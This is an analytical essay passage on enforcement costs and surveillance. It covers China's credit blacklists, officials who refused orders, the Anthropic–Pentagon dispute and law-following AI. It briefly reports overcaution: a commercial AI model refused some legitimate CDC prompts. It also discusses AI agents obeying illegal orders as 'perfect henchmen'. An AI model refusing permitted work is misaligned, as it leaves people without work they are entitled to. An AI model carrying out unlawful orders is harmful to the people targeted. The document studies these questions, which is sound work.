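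Very different debts can therefore lead to the same penalty. MERICS describes a company that owed about 600 yuan (roughly $86) and was put on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of a billion yuan. Paying the debt ends the ban, so the ban puts pressure on debtors who have the money but leaves those who don't with no way out. Some state schools went further and refused to admit children whose parents were on the list, although excluding children was never part of the list's purpose.

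Courts also use the list to shame people. In August 2026, Ifeng's *132 Defaulters Exposed at Once* (2026) carried notices from courts in Jiangxi province naming 132 debtors. The notice asked readers to check whether they knew anyone on the list and to urge them to pay, so the courts could get unpaid help with enforcement from people who know the debtors.

The steps before the refusal still take a lot of work, because someone has to hear the case, search for assets and judge whether the debtor can pay. In the first half of 2025, Chinese courts accepted 5.3 million new enforcement cases and added 1.03 million names to the list, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). That is about one listing for every five cases.

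### A shrinking list

In 2024 the defaulter list shrank for the first time in a decade. Courts added 2.46 million defaulters, 23.4 percent fewer than in 2023 (Global Times, *China reports strengthened crackdown on telecom fraud, corruption, and crimes against minors*), and removed 2.82 million (Zhitong Finance, 2025). New listings fell by another 2.5 percent in the first half of 2025, and the list shrank by 5.2 percent over the whole year (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*).

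Better compliance cannot be the main reason for the decline in listings, because new enforcement cases rose by 13.6 percent in the first half of 2025 while listings fell. The court's enforcement officials say the decline shows that their methods work, and the share of civil rulings that people obeyed without further action did rise by 2.7 percentage points that year.

A change of policy explains more of it. In January 2024 the court's president, Zhang Jun, called for judges to consider individual circumstances (China Daily, *Top Court vows pressure on judgment debtors while pushing for humanized measures*, 2024). Since then courts have tried to separate debtors who will not pay from those who cannot. The Supreme People's Court (2026) says in its annual report to the legislature that courts no longer list people who have nothing to seize. Courts can also give a grace period to debtors who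 are trying to pay. A food supplier in Anhui province, for example, got time to keep trading and repaid 9 million yuan (about $1.3 million) on schedule.

This relief takes staff time, because a judge has to look into each debtor's means. The top court was adding work to a process it could have left almost automatic. The relief may also be smaller than the shorter list suggests, because the travel ban comes from a court order restricting a person's spending, and a court can issue that order without listing the person.

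### How Gu kept travelling

The refusal stops people only when they buy from sellers that apply it. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor surnamed Gu in Jiangsu province who bought plane and high-speed rail tickets while under a spending ban. It is unclear how he got the tickets. He made 25 trips abroad, including to the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and spent 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) on travel, massage parlours, gifts to video game streamers and the like. He avoided the freeze on his bank account by linking his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat, and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each.

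Another debtor told a court that he needed medical treatment, persuaded it to lift his spending ban temporarily, and went abroad to gamble.

Courts convicted both men, but such cases need investigators and a trial. In 2025 Chinese courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to obey rulings, or about one for every 2,000 people on the list. Automatic sanctions cost little and reach nearly everyone on the list, but very few people face the costly prosecutions that deter evasion.

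The courts have responded by collecting more data. They now work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation regulator, to trace debtors and their assets. In 2025 they set up a single online platform for these searches. But catching someone like Gu early would require monitoring the accounts of relatives who owe nothing.

### Points in "Meritown"

The city schemes come closest to the popular picture. Liu and Rona-Tas studied one in Meritown, their name for a north-eastern city of a million people that the government treats as a national model. They analysed its 2019 rules and 45 other local documents. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

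Every adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points, linked to their identity number. Of the 389 rules, 124 added points and 265 deducted them or lowered a person's grade. The grades ran from AAA, which brought perks such as a discount on heating bills, to D, which brought police monitoring. Residents could appeal online.

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
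| 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Running a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Tutoring privately while teaching at a state school | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |

*Examples from SCCEI's summary of Liu and Rona-Tas.*

The scheme only added up points, whereas a court would consider intent and circumstances. Someone who lost points for abusing a relative could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering.

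About two-thirds of the conduct that lost people points already broke a law or regulation, so much of the scheme punished people a second time for the same act. For the rest, local officials could penalise people for things that no law prohibited. The rules also followed official campaigns, since changing a points table is much easier than passing a law. The city added rewards for volunteering when it wanted to promote civic spirit, and it quickly wrote new rules for masks and disease control when COVID-19 arrived.

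Officials were watched more closely than other residents. Government staff could lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they had to earn extra points every year to remain eligible for promotion. From 2020, only volunteering counted towards this requirement. Officials also had more chances to gain points than ordinary residents, who depended mostly on small rewards. Rural people did worst, with 28 percent of the penalties and 6 percent of the reward opportunities, compared with 12 percent of the penalties and 48 percent of the reward opportunities for urban residents.

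Some of the data came from the traffic police and banks. Village and neighbourhood staff reported everyday conduct, such as how people dealt with their rubbish. The city's information about a household therefore depended on who was looking and what that person chose to write down. An automatic score might seem to remove this sort of discretion.

### Why the pieces never joined up

China's agencies cooperated badly. MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in shaping social credit, some with conflicting aims. Agencies with sector blacklists effectively shared only 10 to 25 percent of their entries with the central databases, so a blacklisted firm could often avoid the penalties other bodies were supposed to add. Many local offices relied on Excel sheets or WeChat, and some published their records as images.

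*Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation, attributes much of the gap between plan and practice to competing agencies and tension between Beijing and local governments. Funding was also short, and local officials had little reason to spend it on a project that nobody had defined. According to The China Story, when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, the officials asked the researchers to explain it.

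The judgment-defaulter list avoided most of these problems. One institution runs it, defaulters are listed for failing to obey a court ruling, and every ticket seller can use identity numbers to see whom to refuse.

Legal objections also stopped some of the schemes. Chinese legal scholars complained that officials were stretching "credit" to cover minor misconduct, such as eating on the subway. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered cities to use points only for rewards. At the end of 2020 the central government said officials could blacklist people only for serious violations of the law, and threatened to abolish local pilots that did not comply. Cities then cancelled or quietly dropped most of their pilots. Rongcheng, the best-known one, made its scheme voluntary. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody there cared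 about points any more.

### Narrower lists and easier exits

In 2025 and 2026 the government kept building the system but set firmer limits on it. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council (2025) called for unified rules and lawful rewards and penalties. They also told officials to record when governments break promises, such as those made to investors, and to bar those governments from applying for certain public funds.

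National lists issued in 2026 fix 13 categories of public credit information and 14 penalties that agencies may use, according to GMT8 Press. The lists are valid for two years. Some local laws have also become narrower. The Chaoyang city legislature's *Social Credit Regulations* (2026) define social credit as whether people meet their legal duties and keep their agreements in social and economic life, which gives little basis for points about rubbish or volunteering.

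China is still creating blacklists, with more safeguards than before. The financial regulator's first list of seriously dishonest people and firms took effect in October 2026. It covers three situations, including obtaining a loan by fraud (Ni 2026, *Rules Issued for a List of Seriously Dishonest Entities*). The regulator must warn people before listing them and let them reply, and they can apply for early removal after a year.

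The most general change is the NDRC's credit-repair rules, which took effect on 1 April 2026. Credit repair means getting a negative record removed from public view after correcting the misconduct. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide for companies from the law firm CMS, describes three levels.

| Level | Examples | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Very large fine, closure order, entry on a blacklist | 1 to 3 years |
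| General | Large fine, confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Minor | Warning, small fine | Up to 3 months, or not at all |

*Summarised from CMS.*

A company can apply to repair its record once the minimum period has passed. It must have fixed the problem, met all its obligations and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. It applies through the government's Credit China website and should get an answer within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. A company that lies gets a new public record for three years, during which it cannot apply to repair the old one. When the maximum period ends, the website removes the record automatically.

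Removing a record matters only if other agencies learn of it. Article 3 of the rules, in the text circulated by the Yuzhong district government in Chongqing (2026), therefore requires the national platform to stop sharing a repaired record, and requires agencies to update their ratings and lift the penalties. If agencies shared only a small part of their blacklists, some may also miss the corrections. A person could then remain under a penalty because one office was still using an old spreadsheet.

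Automation also lets authorities forgive people in bulk. The People's Bank of China (2025) had its credit register hide late payments from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) each if the borrower repaid by the end of March 2026. The register identified the qualifying records automatically, so borrowers did not have to apply. Officers doing this by hand would have had to open each file.

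### Public opinion and critics

The evidence on what Chinese people think of the credit system is limited. The media scholar Haiqing Yu writes that most urban Chinese support the system and the logic behind it (Yu, in *China in a Time of Change*), but she gives no survey data. In a China Youth Daily poll that MERICS cites, 83.9 percent of respondents feared that officials might blacklist them without their knowledge. Someone who supports the system because it makes debtors pay may still fear a clerical mistake.

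Few people joined the voluntary point schemes. About 5 percent of residents in Xiamen, 1.5 percent in Wuhu and 15 percent in Hangzhou activated an account, and even fewer used it regularly. The low uptake suggests that the rewards were not worth much, but it is weak evidence about support for the blacklists.

The defaulter list benefits people who win court cases. Courts recovered 24 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion) in unpaid wages in 2025, in 75,000 cases. If enforcement were as expensive as it used to be, many workers would win a ruling and never be paid. But loan disputes were the most common civil cases that year, at 4.8 million, so the list also helps lenders a great deal.

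Officials have used the same tools against people who annoyed them. In Inner Mongolia in 2020, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected COVID-19 patient. In Meritown, two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal but unwelcome to officials. Some penalties for political conduct immediately lowered a person's grade.

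These cases don't show how often this happens. MERICS found that the government generally leaves political surveillance to separate and more intrusive police systems, including the camera networks that face recognition can search. Still, a local official can blacklist someone they have already picked out, which punishes that person without a trial or a prison cell, and threatening to do so takes even less effort.

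### How little of it is AI

Almost none of this depends on AI. Refusing a ticket takes a database lookup, court staff choose whom to list, and volunteers did much of the scoring in the early city schemes. In 2021 MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects. In March 2026 the Supreme People's Court told legislators that AI may only assist judges, who alone bear responsibility for decisions. Chinese guidance on companies' credit that Webull reproduced in August 2026 calls only for officials to "explore" using AI for early warnings.

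Of China's credit systems, a risk index for companies comes closest to prediction. It estimates how likely a firm is to break the rules and how much harm that would do, and the result determines how many random inspections the firm gets. Some local versions have counted social media comments, which a competitor could fake, or treated a young legal representative as a sign of risk. Inspectors who visit firms rated as risky more often will find more violations there, just as police find more crime in areas they patrol more because crime was predicted there.

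AI could reduce the costs that still limit these systems. A model that reads bank records and property registers could help courts decide, in millions of cases, whether a debtor is hiding money. Courts might then spare more people who cannot pay, or they might list everyone who can. Software that recognises behaviour on camera could replace the neighbourhood staff who reported rubbish and quarrels, letting a city score conduct that it never had enough people to record.

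China's experience weakens the fear that a government will enforce every rule once punishment becomes easy. The Chinese state wanted people to follow its rules, faced no independent courts or opposition parties, and could refuse people tickets with little effort. It still abandoned most of its citizen scoring and shortened its main blacklist. Poor data and rivalry between agencies partly explain these changes, and better software would help with the data. The rest came from central orders, which the central government can withdraw as quickly as its agencies wrote the pandemic rules.

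## Officials who can refuse to carry out orders

Beijing needed local officials to carry out the orders that ended most of China's citizen scoring, and it would need them again to bring the scoring back. Enforcement friction includes the need for this cooperation, which money cannot always buy. Even a government with an unlimited budget depends on thousands of people, any of whom may refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it.

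Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that police, soldiers and intelligence officers tie a government to its population in two ways. The government cannot badly mistreat these officials, or the part of the population they come from, because the officials could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also use their discretion and refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole force.

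Both ties weaken if machines do more of the work. A government with fewer police and soldiers has fewer people to keep loyal, and software feels no sympathy for the people it watches. Kulveit and colleagues say this is one reason governments will want AI, since systems that stay under control do not build power bases, take bribes or object on principle. The independence that lets officials refuse cruel orders also lets some of them sell favours, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state that relies on AI might have less petty corruption and less crime.

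A superior can pass a refused order to someone else, so a refusal stops an operation only if many people refuse together or the person who refuses is hard to replace. A single leak, however, can be enough to stop it. If each person who knows about a secret programme has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody will is about 5 percent with 10 people, 39 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 1,000.

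The real chance is probably much lower, at least among people who chose intelligence work. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. The public first saw the court order behind the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave it to reporters. Congress ended the programme in 2015. The programme needed few people to run because phone companies already kept the records in databases, so this kind of secrecy became easier before modern AI.

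### East Germany's secret police

Thorough surveillance used to need many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, or about one full-time employee for every 180 people. At the same ratio, the United States would need 1.9 million staff, who would cost about $250 billion a year at FBI pay. Patel estimates that reading every camera in the country would cost about $30 billion.

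Stasi staff listened to telephone calls, steamed letters open and wrote up what informants told them. States could now automate the collection with digital networks and cheap storage, but they still needed people to listen and read until AI could transcribe speech and summarise text.

The East German government fell despite all this knowledge. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militia. Local officials got no clear order from Berlin and decided not to use force. A month later Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin Wall crossing, faced a growing crowd. His superiors gave him no useful instructions, so he opened the gate.

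Neither case was open defiance, because nobody had given a clear order to shoot. But the Stasi's difficulty came at the action stage, where it needed people willing to hurt a crowd. AI mostly replaces people who watch and analyze, so a government with today's software would still have needed someone to guard Jäger's gate.

### Nixon's list

In May 1971 President Richard Nixon's own taping system recorded him telling aides that he wanted an IRS commissioner who would go after his enemies and leave his friends alone. Johnnie Mac Walters became commissioner that August. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of several hundred staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked the IRS to investigate them.

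Walters told Dean that this would be disastrous and took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe, and in 1973 he handed it to a congressional committee.

Walters's refusal protected the people on the list because he ran the agency that would have done the audits and his superior backed him. The cost of the audits would not have protected them, since 500 in-person audits would cost only about $3.2 million even at recent prices.

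Automation would make a request like Dean's easier to hide, because an official could change the software's target without naming anyone. An examiner who received the resulting cases would see ordinary tax returns.

### Officials who complied

A few years earlier, the IRS had given in to pressure from the White House. In 1969 it set up the Special Service Staff, a unit that built files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of them chosen for their politics. The unit operated until 1973, through most of Walters's time in charge.

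Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how, in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, mostly women, children and old people. He offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen out of roughly 500 stepped forward. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the shooting avoided it in the end. Although refusing carried little risk, most men obeyed and the massacre went ahead.

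A more senior officer's refusal may not stop an operation either. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against the student protests. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial sent him to prison. Under another commander, the 38th Army took a leading part in the killings of 3 and 4 June.

Governments have also weakened officials' ties to the population without using machines, by recruiting outsiders. Bahrain, whose Sunni rulers govern a largely Shia population, has long hired Sunni police from Pakistan and other countries.

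Discretion can also harm the people the law is meant to protect. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. Federal soldiers escorted the students in on President Eisenhower's orders. Anyone who wants officials to be able to refuse orders has to accept refusals like the governor's or find a way to distinguish them from justified ones.

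Refusal is an unreliable safeguard. It has worked best when the person refusing held a post essential to the operation, or when superiors hesitated.

### How many people China still needs

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance still relies mainly on labour and organisation. The Communist Party has branches in neighbourhoods, workplaces and universities, so it can spread the work among ordinary police, local officials and informants, and does not need a secret police as large, relative to population, as the Stasi. Pei estimates from local records that around 1 percent of the population are informants, which is more than ten million people and about the same share as in East Germany.

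Pei points out that the party kept control in the 1990s, before it had networks of cameras. Technology made an existing organisation more effective, so a dictator who imports the cameras without the organisation should expect less from them. On this account, the Chinese state still depends on a great many people, but many of them do so little that refusing would hardly matter. If an informant stops reporting on a neighbour, a camera may now watch the neighbour instead.

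In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether police facial recognition reduces protest in China. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose markedly in the quarter after unrest.

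Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing later protests across places would be misleading. The team instead looked at weather that makes people more likely to protest, because the weather has nothing to do with police budgets. The same weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere, which suggests that the technology deterred people.

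The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. Police who bought cameras may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, and Chinese censors affect which protests reach the news. The researchers also found that companies with facial recognition contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years, so repression helped pay for better tools.

Pei and the Beraja team could both be right, since fewer protests do not show that the police needed fewer people. But facial recognition probably makes police work easier on officers' consciences. The officers in Leipzig faced 70,000 people at once. With a list of names from facial recognition, police can let a march finish and then visit the marchers at home, one at a time. An officer who would refuse to beat a crowd may see little wrong with asking one person a few questions.

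Sania and colleagues found that AI systems directed by executive authorities, especially in security and military institutions, often have no formal oversight. The staff who run such a system may then be the only people able to object.

### Anthropic's refusal

Software reduces the number of officials a government needs, but someone has to supply it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

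Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Where this is legal, he wrote, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He did support using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

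The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a company setting limits beyond those in the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

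The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since Parnell's assurance covered surveillance that the Pentagon regards as illegal, while Amodei was worried about surveillance that is legal. The Pentagon had a fair point that elected governments, not company executives, should decide what the law allows. But a promise to follow the law does little to answer the objection that the law has not kept up with AI.

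Anthropic's limit was also weaker than the quarrel suggested, because it was only a promise in a contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. An official who refuses an order at least knows what the order is, but Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if someone inside the government had told it.

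On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Even so, by April the government was discussing using Anthropic's next model, Mythos.

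### OpenAI's agreement

Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", but rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software, and engineers with security clearance take part. OpenAI could therefore see more than Anthropic could, and it says it could end the contract if the government broke it.

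The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. It left unclear whether this covered records that an agency buys, since the law already allows such purchases. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed within days on new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that nobody had formally signed the new language.

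The word "deliberate" still leaves a loophole, because an agency that collects Americans' messages while watching foreigners could say it was not tracking Americans deliberately. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's changing explanations that week had raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

Anthropic's withdrawal therefore did little to keep AI from the Pentagon, which found another supplier the same day. Like a leak, the refusal had more effect through publicity, which led OpenAI's contract to cover purchased data.

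### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found no evidence in the record that Anthropic could interfere with models it had already delivered. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The ruling therefore protects a company from being blacklisted for refusing, but does not oblige the government to accept the company's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the decision.

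On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The 2 to 1 ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

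On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

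The dispute has already shown other suppliers what a refusal can cost. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Few companies would risk such losses to prevent a lawful use of their product.

### AI agents that obey the law

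O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building the refusal into the software. They worry that AI agents will become perfect henchmen, loyal to whoever gives the orders and willing to break the law for them. They want agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its user but refuse to do anything illegal. It would interpret statutes much as an official does, so nobody would have to translate them into code. Agents would have legal duties without needing legal rights.

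Nixon's list shows how this might work. Since 1998 federal law has prohibited the president and White House staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and has required IRS employees to report such requests. An agent that follows the law would refuse a request like Dean's, and so would every copy of it. At Józefów, by contrast, most of the men obeyed, so the commander could do without those who refused.

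An indirect order would be harder to catch. Suppose an official tells an agent to look more closely at everyone who claims a certain tax deduction, knowing that the president's opponents claim it more often than other people do. The official's motive might make the instruction illegal, but the agent would not see that motive.

The proposal does not help where the surveillance is lawful. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", and a law-following agent would provide that. If an agency may legally buy location records from a broker, the agent would follow an order to buy them for every American and link them together. A human analyst might refuse the same order because of its scale.

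The law is also often unsettled. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the police need a warrant for data they buy, so an agent would have to form its own view or accept the view of the government's lawyers, who work for the people giving the order.

A company could train its models to refuse some lawful requests too, but it would have to decide which ones, and mistakes would obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Officials each judge an order separately, while a company that trains a model makes one judgement for all its copies. A government that dislikes that judgement can change suppliers or run an open-source model, which no supplier can withdraw.

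## Law-breaking and the reform of bad laws

An official who refuses to enforce a bad law can protect people from it for a while, but the law remains until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Some writers argue that such reform depends on laws being hard to enforce, because a society finds out that a law is wrong partly when people break it without getting caught.

### The argument in steps

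In June 2013, a week after the first Snowden leaks, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike published a short essay on why this matters. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana, and Minnesota had just voted to allow same-sex marriage. The reasoning of Marlinspike (2013), in *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, runs roughly like this:

1. Voters can repeal a law once they think it is wrong.
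2. People want things largely because they have experienced them or seen others do so, and talk about another way of living is a poor substitute.
3. While a law forbids something, only people who break the law can supply that experience.
4. If the police caught and jailed every offender at once, hardly anyone would try the forbidden thing.
5. Voters would then have little reason to change their minds, and the law would stay.

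Minnesota's sodomy law in effect made gay relationships illegal until 2001. Marlinspike asks how the state could have decided to permit same-sex marriage if nobody had ever seen a same-sex couple.

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, makes the same case with an analogy from evolution. Mutations give a species variety, and the environment favours some variants over others. Breaches of the law similarly give legislators and judges something to choose from. Custers accepts that most mutations, like most breaches of the law, do no good. One of his examples is blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and some later repealed.

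Blasphemy is a weak example for Marlinspike's argument, because people who publish blasphemous books aren't hiding and prosecutors had lost interest. Custers also includes civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to challenge it, as opponents of racial segregation did. Cheap detection is a much greater threat to a couple who need privacy than to a protester who wants the police to notice.

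The third step is also too strong, because people can learn from places where the conduct is legal. After Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, the rest of the country could see that it did no harm, without women having to vote in secret. Secret law-breaking matters most when every state forbids the same conduct, as every American state did with sodomy until 1961.

### How the sodomy laws ended

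Police rarely enforced sodomy laws against couples at home. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 decision that ended these laws, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that past prosecutions had often involved force or minors. It also noted Texas's 1994 admission that it had never prosecuted consenting adults for acts in private. Watching bedrooms would have been expensive, and neither partner had a reason to complain.

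Gay people who met in public had much less protection. Police raided bars and sent plain-clothes officers into parks, usually relying on offences such as disorderly conduct. Even an unenforced sodomy law could do damage. In 1995 Virginia's highest court gave custody of Sharon Bottoms's young son to his grandmother, citing among its reasons that sex between women was a felony in the state.

Thomas argues in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?* (2024) that weak enforcement made it easier for gay couples to live together, which helped to change their neighbours' attitudes. Schneier makes a similar point in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018). He thinks that openness finally defeated the prejudice, but that people first needed privacy to experiment and organise.

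In 1982 a police officer in Atlanta arrested Michael Hardwick in his own bedroom under Georgia's sodomy law. Four years later, in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the Supreme Court upheld the law by 5 votes to 4. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, had told one of his law clerks that he had never met a gay person, not knowing that the clerk was gay.

In 1998 police near Houston answered a false report about a gun and arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner. The two men spent the night in custody and were each fined $200, according to FindLaw's *The Lawrence v. Texas Decision Explained*. This time the Supreme Court struck down the Texas sodomy law, by 6 votes to 3.

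Both challenges began with an arrest in a private home, so the arrest alone cannot explain why only the second succeeded. Opinion had also changed. Between the two decisions, the number of states with sodomy laws fell from 25 to 13, by the U.S. Supreme Court's count. This change supports Marlinspike's argument. But Powell's remark suggests that secrecy also hid gay people from the judges who decided their cases, and Lawrence would have had no conviction to appeal without a rare act of enforcement.

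A sodomy law would be much easier to enforce today than in the past, and AI is only part of the reason. In 2021 a Catholic news site exposed a senior American priest by searching commercially available location data linked to the dating app Grindr, and he resigned. Police in Egypt have used fake dating profiles to find and arrest gay men, but an officer has to spend time on each conversation. Custers mentions chatbots that could talk to people online to find out whether they had broken a rule, and one program could hold thousands of these conversations at once.

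### Marijuana

American police always enforced marijuana laws to some extent. They made about 850,000 marijuana arrests in 2010, but about 29 million people used the drug that year, so a typical user's risk of arrest was under 3 percent. Most users could therefore learn its effects from their own experience. Support for legalisation rose from 12 percent of Americans in 1969 to more than half, and Thomas thinks full enforcement would probably have slowed that change.

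Some of the evidence came from people who broke the law almost openly. In the 1990s, a San Francisco club sold marijuana to people with AIDS and other illnesses, and the city tolerated it. State agents raided the club in August 1996, and three months later Californians voted to legalise medical use.

Thomas calls low enforcement a "double-edged sword". Attitudes to recreational drugs changed most among college-educated white people, who could break the law with the least risk. Courts continued to convict young Black men disproportionately, although drug use differs little by race. A history that covers the experimentation but not these convictions leaves out much of the harm.

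### Reform through debate, courts and strict enforcement

Reformers can also argue for change without breaking the law. Illinois dropped its sodomy law in 1961, when it adopted a new criminal code influenced by legal experts. Gay Americans had little public voice at the time, so this is a good example of reform through professional debate. Even so, it came after Alfred Kinsey's surveys had reported that a great many Americans broke the laws on sex, evidence that would not have existed if everyone had obeyed them.

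Courts are less useful for reforming a law that is hardly ever enforced. In 1961 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state almost never prosecuted anyone, so the ban stayed in force. Estelle Griswold and a doctor then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and police arrested them. A court fined them $100 each, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban in their case.

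President Ulysses Grant made the general point a century earlier, in his 1869 inaugural address, which Salem Press reprints. He promised to execute every law whether or not he approved of it, and said he knew of no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". Milestone Documents' *Ulysses S. Grant* contrasts him with his predecessor, Andrew Johnson, who had tried to thwart laws he disliked. A bad law that officials enforce only now and then affects few voters, so politicians have little reason to repeal it.

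The lawyer Steven Foster describes a modern version of Grant's argument in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, before arguing against it. If cameras fined every driver who went 1 mph over the limit, he suggests, public anger should push representatives to raise the limit. The complaints in Foshan and Fresno both brought quick changes, as Grant would have expected.

Grant and Marlinspike differ over what people do when they are sure to be caught. If they keep breaking the law, the state punishes them in large numbers and they complain, but if they stop, there are few punishments to complain about and the law looks like a success. Which of these happens depends on how hard the law is to obey and how severe the penalty is. In Fresno, most watering violations continued despite the automated fines, and many householders were angry. Few people would smoke marijuana if they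 were certain to go to jail for it. A gay man could obey a sodomy law only by giving up sex with the people he was attracted to, and many would probably have done so in silence if punishment had been certain.

People who suffer under a law also need political influence to get it changed. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery, through Boston to a ship that took him back to Virginia. Burns could not vote, and although the march turned many people in Massachusetts against the Fugitive Slave Act, Congress did not repeal it until 1864, during the Civil War.

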